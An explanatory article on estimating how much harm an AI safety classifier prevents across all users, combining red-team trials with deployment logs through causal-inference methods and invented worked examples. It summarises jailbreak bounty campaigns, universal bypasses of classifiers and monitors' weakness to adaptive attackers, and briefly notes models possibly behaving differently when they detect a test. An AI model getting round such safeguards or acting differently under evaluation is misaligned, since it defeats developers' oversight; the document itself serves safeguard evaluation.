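# Estimating an AI safeguard's effect on all users from a restricted trial and confounded deployment logs

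## What is being estimated, and from which data

An AI safeguard is a measure that reduces harmful use of a model once people outside the company can use it. A common form is the safety classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors exchanges between users and the main model and intervenes when they become dangerous. For example, Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a request that triggers a classifier goes to a less capable model instead.

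A developer that adds such a safeguard will want to know how much harm it prevents across all users. Two kinds of data are relevant. In a red-team trial, recruited or automated testers try to get harmful output from the model, with the safeguard switched on or off at random. Randomisation makes the results with and without the safeguard comparable, but the trial covers few kinds of user and use. Deployment logs record real use by everyone, but nobody randomised who had the safeguard, so the logs mix its effect with the effects of any other differences between accounts with and without it.

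Medical researchers face the same trade-off, and most methods for handling it come from medical statistics and econometrics. *Synthesized Difference in Differences* (Strobl and Lasko, 2021) explains that clinical trials exclude many of the people who will eventually take a drug, because doctors are reluctant to assign severely ill patients to treatments at random and some patients object. Hospital records include those people, but doctors considered each patient's condition when choosing a treatment, so patients who took the drug already differed from those who didn't.

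*A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2023) warns that the error from an unrepresentative trial can be larger than the error from confounding in an observational study. Which error is larger depends on the case, so the trial does not always give the better estimate.

### What would have happened otherwise

Statisticians define the effect of a treatment through *potential outcomes*. For a single risky request (one on a topic the developer regards as dangerous, whoever sends it), let Y(1) be the outcome with the safeguard on and Y(0) the outcome with it off. The outcome is 1 if the model produces a harmful completion (an answer of real use for doing harm) and 0 if it does not. The safeguard's effect on that request is Y(1) − Y(0), which is −1 when the safeguard stops a harmful completion that would otherwise have gone out and 0 when it makes no difference. Nobody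 can observe both outcomes for the same request, so the effect has to be estimated.

The *treatment* is having the safeguard (A = 1) rather than not having it (A = 0). *Covariates*, written X, are recorded features of the user or request, such as the product, the language or earlier flags on the account. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) uses the same notation for language models in general, where A is any choice the engineers make about the system. This notation requires the assumption that the outcome of a request depends on whether that request had the safeguard and not on who else had it. The assumption fails if a blocked user moves to an unprotected account.

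*Confounding* is a difference in outcomes that arises because users with and without the safeguard already differed in other ways. Frauen and colleagues illustrate it with a router, a program that decides which of several models answers a query. If the router sends harder queries to the larger model, that model will do worse in the logs, though it may be better on any given query.

Vetting creates the same problem for safeguards. Anthropic lets some users work with models whose output its classifiers do not restrict, after manually checking the organisation's legitimacy and security practices. Its Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the safeguards lifted in some areas, initially for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* likewise gives selected institutions a less restricted service. If an analyst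 compared these exempt users with everyone else, the direction of the error would depend on the outcome counted. Vetted biologists ask for and get a lot of sensitive detail, so counting sensitive answers would make the safeguard look better than it is. Counting actual misuse would make it look worse, because the company has already checked the users who are exempt.

*Selection* is a separate problem that concerns who gets into the data. A trial of English-language chat includes no data from people who reach the model through software in another language. Randomising within the trial removes confounding among participants but does not correct for selection. Selection matters if the safeguard works differently for the people left out. Applying the result to them then requires the conditions for transportability, under which an effect found in one population can be computed for another.

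### Three averages

Since the effect on a single request is out of reach, analysts estimate averages, and they have to choose over whom.

The *average effect on all users* is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over the whole target population, here all of deployment. It compares a world where every user has the safeguard with a world where none does. The *average effect on users who received the safeguard* takes the mean only over those with A = 1, so it measures the rollout's effect so far. The *average effect within a covariate group*, written τ(x), takes the mean over users or requests that share the features x, such as everyone on the chat product.

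The group effects are the building blocks of the other two. *A Unified Framework for Causal Estimand Selection* (2024) puts this in one formula. If f(x) is the share of the population with features x, then each average is

τ_h = Σ τ(x) h(x) f(x) / Σ h(x) f(x),

with the sums running over the groups (the paper writes integrals, to allow for continuous covariates). The function h(x) picks the population. Setting h(x) = 1 everywhere gives the effect on all users. Setting h(x) to the probability that a member of group x had the safeguard gives the effect on those who received it.

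The two can differ considerably even when the safeguard has the same effect on everyone within a product. Suppose chat makes up 40% of risky requests and the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model, makes up 60%. If the developer switched the safeguard on for half of the chat requests but only a tenth of the API requests, chat would supply 20 of every 26 requests that had the safeguard, or about 77%. A developer who read the average effect over those requests as the effect on all users would be giving chat nearly twice its proper weight.

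This matters because the common before-and-after methods for logs estimate the effect on treated users. Strobl and Lasko point out that investigators more often want the effect on everyone.

### Requests, accounts or users

"All users" still leaves open whether the analyst counts users, messages, sessions or organisations, and the choice can change the result considerably. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, a sevenfold difference within the same traffic. Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5 was that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's estimate that a further Fable 5 safeguard, aimed at the development of competing models, would affect about 0.03% of traffic,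 concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Such a safeguard would barely change an average over requests, but the few organisations it affects may notice it a great deal.

Medical statisticians have faced this problem in trials that randomise whole hospitals or schools instead of individuals. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* (Kahan, Blette and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a participant-average effect, which weights every patient equally, from a cluster-average effect, which weights every hospital equally and so gives more weight to a patient in a small hospital than to one in a large hospital. The distinction applies directly to AI safeguards, with requests in place of patients and accounts in place of hospitals.

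In an invented example, nine accounts send 1,000 risky requests each, and the safeguard cuts their harmful completions by 10 per 1,000 requests. A tenth account sends 9,000 risky requests, and its owner is practised enough that the safeguard cuts only 2 per 1,000. The average effect is −9.2 per 1,000 over accounts but −6 per 1,000 over requests, because the tenth account sends half of the requests. We would expect misuse data to include heavy users who are also skilled at getting round safeguards, so a similar gap is likely in practice.

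Kahan and colleagues show that, for a difference in rates, the two averages differ only when the *effect* varies with the size of the cluster. An odds ratio, however, will typically change with the weighting even if only the underlying level of the outcome varies with size. When they re-analysed a published medical trial, one definition of the effect gave an odds ratio of 1.38 (p = 0.17) and another gave 1.83 (p = 0.03), so only the second was significant at the conventional 5% level. The percentage reductions that developers like to report for safeguards ("cut harmful answers by half") are ratio measures too. Analysts can check whether size matters in their data with the statistical tests developed in *Evaluating Informative Cluster Size in Cluster Randomized Trials* (Blette, Kahan and colleagues, 2025).

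No test can determine which average to estimate. *Saturation in G* (2026) suggests the individual average for outcomes that befall individuals, such as death, and the cluster average when the interest is in the typical cluster. By that reasoning, a safeguard against many small harms, such as fraudulent emails, calls for an average over requests, because each harmful completion does its own damage. For help with a biological weapon, the number of completions matters little because one success may be all an attacker needs. The better outcome is whether a given person *ever* got past the safeguard. But the person is the hardest unit to observe, because logs record accounts. One attacker may hold ten accounts, and one company's API account may carry the traffic of thousands of people.

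The same account can appear in the logs week after week, so the analyst also has to choose how to weight its repeated records. *On estimands in sequential target trial emulation* (2026) shows that, when patients enter an analysis repeatedly, each way of weighting their records implies a different target population. With deployment logs, an analyst can weight every account-week equally, which gives more influence to weeks with more accounts, weight every week equally, or describe the accounts as they were on the day of the rollout.

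### Harm prevented or legitimate requests refused

A safeguard has at least two outcomes worth measuring, and a version that does better on one can do worse on the other. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports two outcomes for four classifier designs. The first is robustness, measured by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities that red-teamers found per thousand queries, where a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that extracts detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous target questions. The second is the burden on ordinary users, measured by the share of production queries refused. The final system had the lowest vulnerability rate, 0.005 per thousand queries, and refused 0.050% of production queries. An earlier two-stage version had a vulnerability rate of 0.009 but refused only 0.036%.

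The robustness half of that comparison is weak. Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system and five in 569,000 on the two-stage version. At the two-stage rate, the expected number in 198,000 attempts is between one and two, so finding one is little evidence of which system is safer.

Refusal rates are also hard to compare because their units differ. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced the design, reported that refusals rose by 0.38% on 5,000 *conversations* from Free and Pro users of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product. Cunningham and colleagues compared that number with their own rate of 0.050% of *queries* and presented the difference as a large improvement. A closer comparison is with their own version of the older design, which refused 0.073% of production queries. A refusal rate also includes requests that the classifier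 was right to refuse.

Announcements to customers tend to lead with this second outcome. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that a retrained classifier sent about 85% fewer biology-related requests to the weaker model. It gave no figure for harmful requests, reporting only that the company had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger". The 85% figure is what matters to a doctor trying to get a lab result interpreted, but readers cannot use it to work out how much harm the safeguard prevents.

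In their comparison, Cunningham and colleagues also used a different source for each outcome. They measured robustness with red-teamers and refusals in real traffic. Neither outcome measures the harm prevented in real traffic.

### The running example

The figures below are invented and concern that missing quantity. The outcome is harmful completions per 1,000 risky requests, so the unit is the request and lower is better. The developer gave the safeguard to only some accounts, and none had it before the rollout. The red-team trial covered only chat.

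| Product | Share of risky requests | Logs: accounts given the safeguard, before → after | Logs: other accounts, before → after | Trial: safeguard off | Trial: safeguard on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 40% | 40 → 30 | 20 → 24 | 36 | 18 |
| API | 60% | 50 → 44 | 30 → 40 | not tested | not tested |

The trial's effect is 18 − 36 = −18: among the testers, the safeguard prevented 18 harmful completions per 1,000 risky requests.

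The simplest way to read the logs is to compare accounts with the safeguard to accounts without it after the rollout. The difference is 30 − 24 = +6 in chat and 44 − 40 = +4 in the API, so accounts with the safeguard produced *more* harmful completions in both products. Weighted by each product's share of risky requests, the overall difference is 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 4 = +4.8. Someone with only these numbers might well conclude that the safeguard does harm and should be removed.

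The columns from before the rollout show what went wrong. Accounts that were about to receive the safeguard already stood at 40 against 20 in chat, and at 50 against 30 in the API. A developer that starts with the accounts that worry it most, those with earlier flags for instance, will produce a pattern like this. In symbols, the raw comparison is a sum of two parts:

raw difference = effect on accounts with the safeguard + difference there would have been anyway.

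The second part is the confounding, the gap between the groups that would exist even without the safeguard. Before the rollout, this gap was 20 per 1,000 in each product, easily enough to hide a real benefit. Its size after the rollout was not observed, and subtracting the earlier gap is valid only under parallel trends, the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the safeguard.

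One simplification will hold for now: within each product, the effect is the same for accounts with and without the safeguard. The effect on those who received it and the effect on everybody then coincide inside chat, and likewise inside the API. This is a strong thing to assume about accounts that started out so different, and a real analyst would have to defend it. It does make the target easy to write down:

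effect on all users = 0.4 × (effect in chat) + 0.6 × (effect in the API).

Analysts must justify every step from the table to a value for that expression. Putting −18 in the first bracket assumes that recruited testers and real chat users respond to the safeguard in the same way. If they do, chat contributes −7.2 to the total. The second bracket has a larger weight than the first, and the only direct data on it come from the logs. Judging by the trial, the raw comparison in those logs has the wrong sign in chat.

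## What a red-team trial measures

A red-team trial measures only one part of the harm that a safeguard is supposed to prevent, and only for a particular group of testers. In the running example, the trial's figure of −18 is therefore not an obvious replacement for the logs' estimate for chat, even though that estimate had the wrong sign.

### Attempts, successes and usefulness

Before a model contributes to any harm, somebody has to try to get a harmful answer, the attempt has to succeed, and the answer has to be of some use. The average harm per request is therefore a product:

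harm per request = a × s × u.

Here a is the *attempt rate*, the share of requests in which someone is trying to get harmful output. The *success rate*, s, is the share of those attempts that end in a harmful completion. The *usefulness*, u, is the extra harm that follows from an average harmful completion, over what the same person would have managed without it. If a safeguard changes only the success rate, from s₀ without it to s₁ with it, then

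effect per request = a × u × (s₁ − s₀).

A red-team trial mostly measures the success rate of testers with a given level of skill, effort and incentive. It can't measure the attempt rate, because attacking the model is the testers' job and the organiser decides how much of it they do. It usually provides little information about usefulness either, because the testers stop once they have the answer. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) summarises a safety evaluation as the question, "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" Answering that question doesn't show how often real users send that input.

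The result depends heavily on the attempt rate. Suppose a trial finds that a safeguard cuts the success rate from 10% to 2%, and that the safeguard also refuses one legitimate request in 2,000. The table applies these invented figures to ten million requests.

| | Attempts are 1 in 100 requests | Attempts are 1 in 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100,000 | 100 |
| Harmful completions without the safeguard | 10,000 | 10 |
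| Harmful completions with the safeguard | 2,000 | 2 |
| Harmful completions prevented | 8,000 | 8 |
| Legitimate requests refused | about 5,000 | about 5,000 |
| Refusals per harmful completion prevented | 0.6 | 625 |

The developer could truthfully report "80% fewer successful attacks" in either case. Whether preventing eight completions justifies 5,000 refusals depends on how useful those completions would be to an attacker. The tradeoff would not be worthwhile for phishing emails, but it could be very worthwhile for instructions that would help somebody make a pathogen.

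Estimating a low attempt rate from real traffic is hard. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Anthropic's model Claude assess each conversation right after responding. This flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. If a detector with those rates ran on ten million conversations and one in 100 was an attempt, about 78,000 of its roughly 177,000 flags would be correct. At one attempt in 100,000, only 78 of about 100,000 flags would be. The detector would flag almost exactly 1% of conversations whether attempts were one in 10,000 or one in 100,000, and a small error in the false-positive rate would hide the difference, so somebody would have to read the flagged conversations to estimate the attempt rate.

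Companies' reports on misuse don't fill the gap. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, but it presents them as the most notable cases, not typical ones. Such reports are better evidence on usefulness, because Anthropic tries to assess each actor's "uplift", meaning how much more harm the actor caused with AI than without it.

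The formula also assumed that the safeguard doesn't change the number of attempts or the usefulness of the answers that get out. In practice it may deter some people from trying, and it may make those answers less useful. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on advanced science questions through two kinds of bypass, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. But the attackers who still get through will tend to be the more capable ones, who can do more with the answers they get.

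The −18 is the change in harmful completions per 1,000 *risky* requests, and not every risky request is an attempt, since students and doctors ask about dangerous topics too. Using −18 for chat assumes that attempts are as common among real risky requests as among the testers' requests. The running example keeps that assumption, but it would be a bad one for a trial in which every tester was attacking. In that case, if only one in ten real risky requests were an attempt and the success rates carried over unchanged, the effect in chat would be −1.8.

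### Designs that estimate an effect

A randomised red-team trial gives both s₀ and s₁. If both groups of testers have the same questions, pay and time, the difference between the two rates is the safeguard's effect on people like them.

Most published red-teaming omits the group without the safeguard. Testers attack the protected model and the developer counts the successful attempts, which gives only s₁. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. The safeguard has a large effect if half of the attempts would have succeeded without it, but no effect if the model's own training to refuse would have stopped 999 in 1,000 anyway.

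A cheaper way to get a comparison is to record attacks and replay each prompt with the safeguard on and off. *Constitutional Classifiers* did this with a random tenth of the queries from its red-teaming. Of these, 14% succeeded against a model with ordinary safety training and no classifiers. Adding a classifier on the user's input cut that to 2%, and adding a second on the model's output cut it to 0.5%.

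Replaying the same prompts removes differences between testers, but it also holds the attackers' behaviour constant. The testers had written these prompts to get past classifiers, often changing the meaning of the question. The paper suggests that this is why so few worked even on an unprotected model. Someone who faced no classifiers could have asked more directly, so the true s₀ was probably higher than 14%, and the safeguard's effect larger than the replay implies.

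A second test in the same paper supports this. The researchers generated attacks automatically and kept those that worked on a model with no safety training. Of these, 86% succeeded against the ordinary model and fewer than 5% against the version with classifiers. The absolute effect is more than 81 percentage points, compared with 13.5 in the replay, while the percentage reduction is about 95% in both. The two tests used different classifiers, questions and grading rules, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that the percentage reduction may vary less across kinds of attack than the absolute effect, which a developer needs to count the harm prevented.

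Replay can instead overstate the safeguard's effect when the attackers had never faced it. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tested a monitor on successful attacks by an automated red-teaming agent. The monitor caught most of them, but the agent had been attacking a different system and had received no feedback from the monitor. The test therefore measures how well the monitor catches recorded attacks, not how attackers would adapt, a limitation noted in the paper. Attackers who could probe the monitor would presumably do better, so s₁ would be higher and the effect smaller.

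A group without the safeguard cannot replace randomisation if the company chose who was in it. Constantin (2026) described in *Anthropic Risk Report* an eleven-month gap in which Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Contractors at work have little in common with the public, so comparing the two would bring back the confounding that a trial is meant to remove.

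### What the published red-teaming found

Anthropic's work on constitutional classifiers provides the best-documented figures for both red-teaming and refusals in real traffic. The table compares the prototype that testers attacked for the 2025 paper with the final system that Cunningham and colleagues published in January 2026. Both groups of testers came through bounty programmes supported by HackerOne, a company that pays outsiders to find security flaws for its clients.

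| | Prototype, 2025 | Final system, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 405 invited from 800 applicants, about 183 active | Bounty testers |
| Top reward | $15,000 | $35,000 |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 1,736 hours, about 198,000 attempts |
| Outcome | No report answered all ten target questions; nine answered more than six | One attack answered more than five of eight target questions, after 30 hours |
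| Randomised group without the safeguard | None | None |
| Refusals in real traffic | About 44% | 0.05% |

The 44% is easy to miss because the 2025 paper's headline figure for refusals is an increase of 0.38 percentage points. That figure comes from a later version with different rules about what to block, and the researchers tested that version only against automated attacks. The prototype that withstood human testers was too restrictive to deploy. The 2026 paper is stronger in this respect because both of its figures describe the same system.

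Neither study randomised the safeguard. Both counted an answer as a success if it contained at least half as much detail as an unrestricted model's answer. The unrestricted model's answers set the pass mark but don't serve as a comparison group. To estimate the classifiers' effect, a study would need testers to attack the same model for the same rewards, with its ordinary safety training but no classifiers.

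Cunningham and colleagues report 0.005 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries. This isn't a success rate in the sense of s either, because the denominator includes everything the testers sent while searching. It is better read as a measure of how hard it is to find the first attack that works on most questions. Once someone has found one, other people can use it straight away, and nearly all of their attempts may succeed.

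Red-team results are also hard to compare between generations of classifiers. Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries on the older design and one in 198,000 on the final system. Between those campaigns the developer raised the top reward, replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers the old questions and grading rubrics to practise on, and changed the model behind the classifiers. Chance could also explain a good part of the gap. At the older rate, testers would find 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time.

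The results also depend heavily on the attackers and their resources. On an intermediate version of the system, no bounty tester found a single attack that got it to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find such universal attacks against the same safeguard, with substantial effort and automated tools. Automation is widening this gap. *Anthropic新AI红客来了！* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that Anthropic's automated attacker found more serious bypasses than human testers in 23 of 24 biology comparisons and tied in the other.

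A public contest also had a different result from the 2025 bounty. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with the system, and one team passed every level with a universal attack. The larger number of participants may not fully explain the difference, because the contest had eight levels instead of the bounty's ten questions.

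Bug bounty programmes select for skill. The programme described in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) was invitation-only and took applications from experienced red-teamers. Such testers are probably much more skilled than the typical person who types a harmful request into a chatbot, and less skilled than a well-funded state group. Their success rate may therefore be too high for estimating how much everyday fraud a safeguard prevents, and too low for estimating its effect on the rare attacker who could do the most damage.

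### A trial of usefulness

Usefulness is the hardest of the three factors to study. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that bears on it directly. The researchers gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to work on five tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned each participant to use either the internet alone or both the internet and AI models.

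Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with anything from a 76% reduction in the completion rate to a 162% increase. The trial was too small to estimate the effect precisely at these low rates, because the researchers had planned for about 40% with AI and 19% without. Participants with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, p = 0.059). A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated a benefit of about 1.4 times for a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

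The trial randomised access to AI models with their safety classifiers off, so it did not test a safeguard. Even a perfect safeguard, which blocked all relevant help, could only return people to what they would manage with the internet. The difference between the two groups is therefore a rough ceiling on the harm that any safeguard could prevent for these people, tasks and models. The best estimate of that ceiling for the core tasks is around zero, but the interval is too wide to rule out a substantial benefit.

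The participants were an unusual group. They came from the Boston area, 81% were undergraduates, none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and all had said they were free for 39 four-hour sessions. A trained biologist might get much more out of the same model by spotting wrong answers and asking better questions. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

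The models are also out of date. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and got GPT-5 only on day 28. Models have improved a great deal since, and people have had more practice with them. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as an estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models. A developer who used this result in late 2026 to argue that biology safeguards prevent almost nothing would be making the implausible assumption that better models are no more useful to novices.

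### How taking part changes behaviour

Even if testers resembled real attackers in every recorded respect, they might behave differently because they were in a trial. Such *trial engagement effects* are familiar from medical trials, where participants may get payment, extra appointments and more attention from staff.

Ross, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Transporting results from a trial to an external target population*, examined a trial of two medicines for opioid addiction. Both are difficult to start, because the patient has to go without opioids first. In the trial, 72% of patients assigned to naltrexone started it, and 94% of those assigned to buprenorphine did. In another trial the figures were 47% and 73%. Comparing two trials can't isolate the effect of payment and extra contact, but Ross and colleagues think that these probably helped. The average outcome for a medicine is

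m × (outcome among patients who start it) + (1 − m) × (outcome among those who don't),

where m is the share who start. Outside the trial, m becomes δ × m, where δ is the ratio of the share who start in ordinary care to the share who start in the trial. If the other trial were a fair guide to ordinary care, δ would be about 0.65 for naltrexone and 0.78 for buprenorphine. Because the ratios differ, the engagement effect doesn't cancel when one medicine is compared with the other. It can't be removed by matching patients on age or medical history either, since the same patient would behave differently in the two settings.

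Carrying on after a refusal in red-teaming corresponds to starting a medicine. Suppose persistent attackers succeed 60% of the time without a safeguard and 20% with it, while people who give up easily succeed 30% of the time without it and 1% with it. If payment makes 90% of testers persistent, the success rate in the trial will fall from 57% to 18.1%. If only 10% of real attackers are persistent, the success rate in deployment will fall from 33% to 2.9%. The trial would then overstate the absolute effect (38.9 percentage points against 30.1) and understate the percentage reduction (68% against 91%). Other numbers could change the direction of these errors, so an analyst can't assume that paid testers make the estimate conservative.

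Payment also directs effort towards whatever earns the reward. In the 2025 bounty, an answer earned money once it had half the detail of an unrestricted model's answer, so testers had no financial reason to go further. The researchers concluded that the most successful reports mainly exploited the grading and did not really defeat the classifiers. Testers also learned which of their answers had passed and could try again, feedback that a novice attacker wouldn't have. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants received hourly pay, a completion bonus and four hours of training in using AI, and they attended 37 of 39 sessions on average. It seems doubtful that a novice working alone would be as persistent.

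The model can also react to a trial, for example by responding more cautiously when it detects signs of a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of evaluations "may be more prevalent than we believe". That warning is about Anthropic's assessment of its models' own conduct, so applying it to misuse tests is an inference.

If the inference holds, randomising the safeguard won't solve the problem, because the same suspicious model answers in both groups. Suppose 10% of attempts would succeed in real use without the safeguard and 2% with it. If suspicion makes the model refuse half of the harmful requests it would otherwise have answered, the trial will show success rates of 5% and 1%. The percentage reduction is still 80%, but the absolute reduction is 4 percentage points instead of 8. The trial underestimates the safeguard's absolute effect here because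 the model refuses some requests that the safeguard would have to stop in deployment.

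## When a trial's result can be carried over to other users

The trial in the running example covered only chat, but 60% of risky requests go through the API. Medical statisticians can sometimes calculate the effect a treatment would have had on people outside a trial, but they need to know how those people differ from the participants in ways that change the effect.

Suppose the only such difference here is whether the developer had flagged an account for suspicious use before the rollout. In the trial, the effect was −26 per 1,000 risky requests for flagged accounts and −10 for the others. Flagged accounts sent half of the trial's requests, so the average effect was −18. They also send half of the risky requests in chat, but only a quarter of those in the API. We would therefore expect a smaller effect in the API, and we can calculate it from the trial's figures if four conditions hold.

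### The conditions

Let S = 1 for a request in the trial and S = 0 for one in the target population. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard formal conditions, which can be summarized as four requirements.

The trial has to be valid. Within each covariate group, requests with and without the safeguard must both occur and must be comparable. Randomisation makes them comparable at the start, but this can change if testers who face the safeguard get discouraged and leave. The remaining attempts will then come from unusually persistent people, and the safeguard will look weaker than it is. A tester who shares a working bypass with everyone else also undermines the trial, because outcomes in one arm then depend on what happened in the other.

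The effect also has to be the same inside and outside the trial for requests with the same covariates:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x, S = 1] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x, S = 0].

This condition would fail if some API customers ran software that automatically rewords a blocked request and sends it again fifty times. Such an account might have no earlier flags, like a tester who gives up after three tries, but the safeguard would probably stop less of what the account sends. As Lee, Yang and colleagues (2020) note in *Improving trial generalizability using observational studies*, researchers can't verify this condition from the data and have to judge its plausibility from their knowledge of the subject.

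Many papers assume that the average outcomes with and without treatment are each the same inside and outside the trial. *Transporting Experimental Results with Entropy Balancing* (Josey, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2020) assumes only that the difference between these averages is the same. This weaker assumption is easier to satisfy because the analyst has to record only the features that change the effect, not those that merely predict the outcome.

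Every kind of request in the target population must have some chance of appearing in the trial. Statisticians call this condition *positivity* and write it as P(S = 1 | X = x) > 0 for every x that occurs in the target. An English-only trial violates it if the safeguard works differently in other languages. *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference* (2025) discusses a trial of medicines for opioid addiction that included no Hispanic women with a history of both amphetamine and benzodiazepine use.

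Positivity applies only to the covariates that the equal-effect condition requires. For example, Dahabreh and colleagues note that results from a trial limited to certain places may still apply elsewhere if location makes no difference once other features are taken into account. The running example depends on this exception because no API request could have been in the trial. Its calculation works only if the product itself doesn't change the safeguard's effect and flags capture everything that does.

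Finally, the treatment has to be the same in the trial and in deployment. *Anchors Away* (2026) warns that differences in protocol, background care, outcome definitions or implementation can mean that one name covers different versions of a treatment. Safeguards change often enough to make this a serious concern. For example, the red-team results for Anthropic's 2025 prototype are weak evidence of how a version relaxed enough to deploy would perform. Even an unchanged classifier is a different treatment if a blocked request ends in a refusal during the trial but goes to a weaker model in deployment. The condition also fails if the trial engagement effects described earlier are present.

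### Generalising and transporting

Degtiar and Rose say an analyst *generalises* a result when the study population is a subset of the target population, and *transports* it when at least part of the study population lies outside the target. Dahabreh and colleagues base the distinction on eligibility instead, and say an analyst transports a result if the target population includes anyone the trial would not have admitted.

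Applying a result from recruited red-teamers to all users counts as transport under either definition. The red-teamers join the trial through a bounty programme rather than being sampled from the model's users, and an invitation-only programme would exclude most of those users. A developer would be generalising if it picked live accounts at random and then randomly switched the safeguard on for some and off for others.

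*Study designs for extending causal inferences from a randomized trial* (Dahabreh, Haneuse and colleagues, 2019) compares trials nested in a sample of the target population with trials that researchers combine with a separate sample. In a nested trial, researchers know what fraction of the non-participants they sampled, so they can reconstruct the whole population. With separate samples, they usually don't know this fraction, so the data identify the effect among non-participants but not the effect in the two groups combined. For example, if an analyst adds 10,000 logged requests to 2,000 from testers, the testers make up a sixth of the file only because of how many records the analyst pulled. This limitation hardly matters for AI safeguards, because testers are a tiny share of the model's users.

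### Averaging over the target

The calculation itself is short. Let f₀(x) be the share of the target population with covariates x. Splitting the target's average effect by covariate group gives

effect in the target = Σ E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x, S = 0] f₀(x).

Because the effect within each group is the same inside and outside the trial, S = 1 can replace S = 0 in the expectation. Because the trial is valid and tests the same treatment, the difference between its two arms then gives the effect in each group:

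effect in the target = Σ {E[Y | X = x, S = 1, A = 1] − E[Y | X = x, S = 1, A = 0]} f₀(x).

The *standardisation* formula averages the trial's effect in each covariate group, weighting each group by its share of the target population. Positivity ensures that the trial has data for every group in this average. The formula takes only the mix of users from the logs, not their outcomes, so confounding in the logs can't bias it.

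The table adds invented rates for each arm of the trial, per 1,000 risky requests.

| | Accounts with earlier flags | Accounts without |
|---|---|---|
| Trial: safeguard off | 52 | 20 |
| Trial: safeguard on | 26 | 10 |
| Effect in the trial | −26 | −10 |
| Share of trial requests | 50% | 50% |
| Share of risky requests in chat | 50% | 50% |
| Share of risky requests in the API | 25% | 75% |

For chat, the formula gives 0.5 × (−26) + 0.5 × (−10) = −18, the same as the trial's average. *Reframing Population-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons as a Transportability Problem* (2026) explains that an unadjusted result carries over when the features that change the effect are equally common in both populations, as flags are here. For the API, the formula gives 0.25 × (−26) + 0.75 × (−10) = −14. Weighting the two products by their shares of risky requests gives

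effect on all users = 0.4 × (−18) + 0.6 × (−14) = −15.6.

This is the transported estimate. It is smaller than the trial's −18 because the safeguard affects flagged accounts most, and those accounts sent half of the risky requests in the trial but send only 35% of all risky requests.

The estimate of −15.6 for all users assumes that flags capture everything about API use that changes the safeguard's effect. If automated retries halved the effect in the API, from −14 to −7, the effect on all users would be −11.4. We could not detect this error from the data used to make the estimate.

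### Weighting the trial to look like the target

The analyst can calculate each group's effect directly when there is one yes-or-no covariate, but with twenty, most groups will contain few or no trial requests, so the analyst needs a statistical model. The analyst can model the outcome in each arm of the trial and average the predictions over the target. Alternatively, the analyst can model who takes part and reweight the trial's requests so that their covariates match the target's.

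The weight for a group should be f₀(x)/f₁(x), where f₁(x) is the group's share of the trial. By Bayes' rule,

f₀(x)/f₁(x) = [P(S = 0 | X = x) / P(S = 1 | X = x)] × [P(S = 1) / P(S = 0)].

The last factor is the same for every request, so it cancels when the analyst divides by the sum of the weights. The remaining weight is the inverse of the odds of being in the trial, which is why the method is called *inverse-odds weighting*.

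Suppose the trial has 1,000 requests from flagged accounts and 1,000 from the others, and the analyst draws 10,000 risky requests from the logs, of which 3,500 are from flagged accounts. The weight is 3,500/1,000 = 3.5 for trial requests from flagged accounts and 6,500/1,000 = 6.5 for the rest. The weighted rate with the safeguard off is (3.5 × 52 + 6.5 × 20)/10 = 31.2, and with it on, it is (3.5 × 26 + 6.5 × 10)/10 = 15.6, so the difference is again −15.6.

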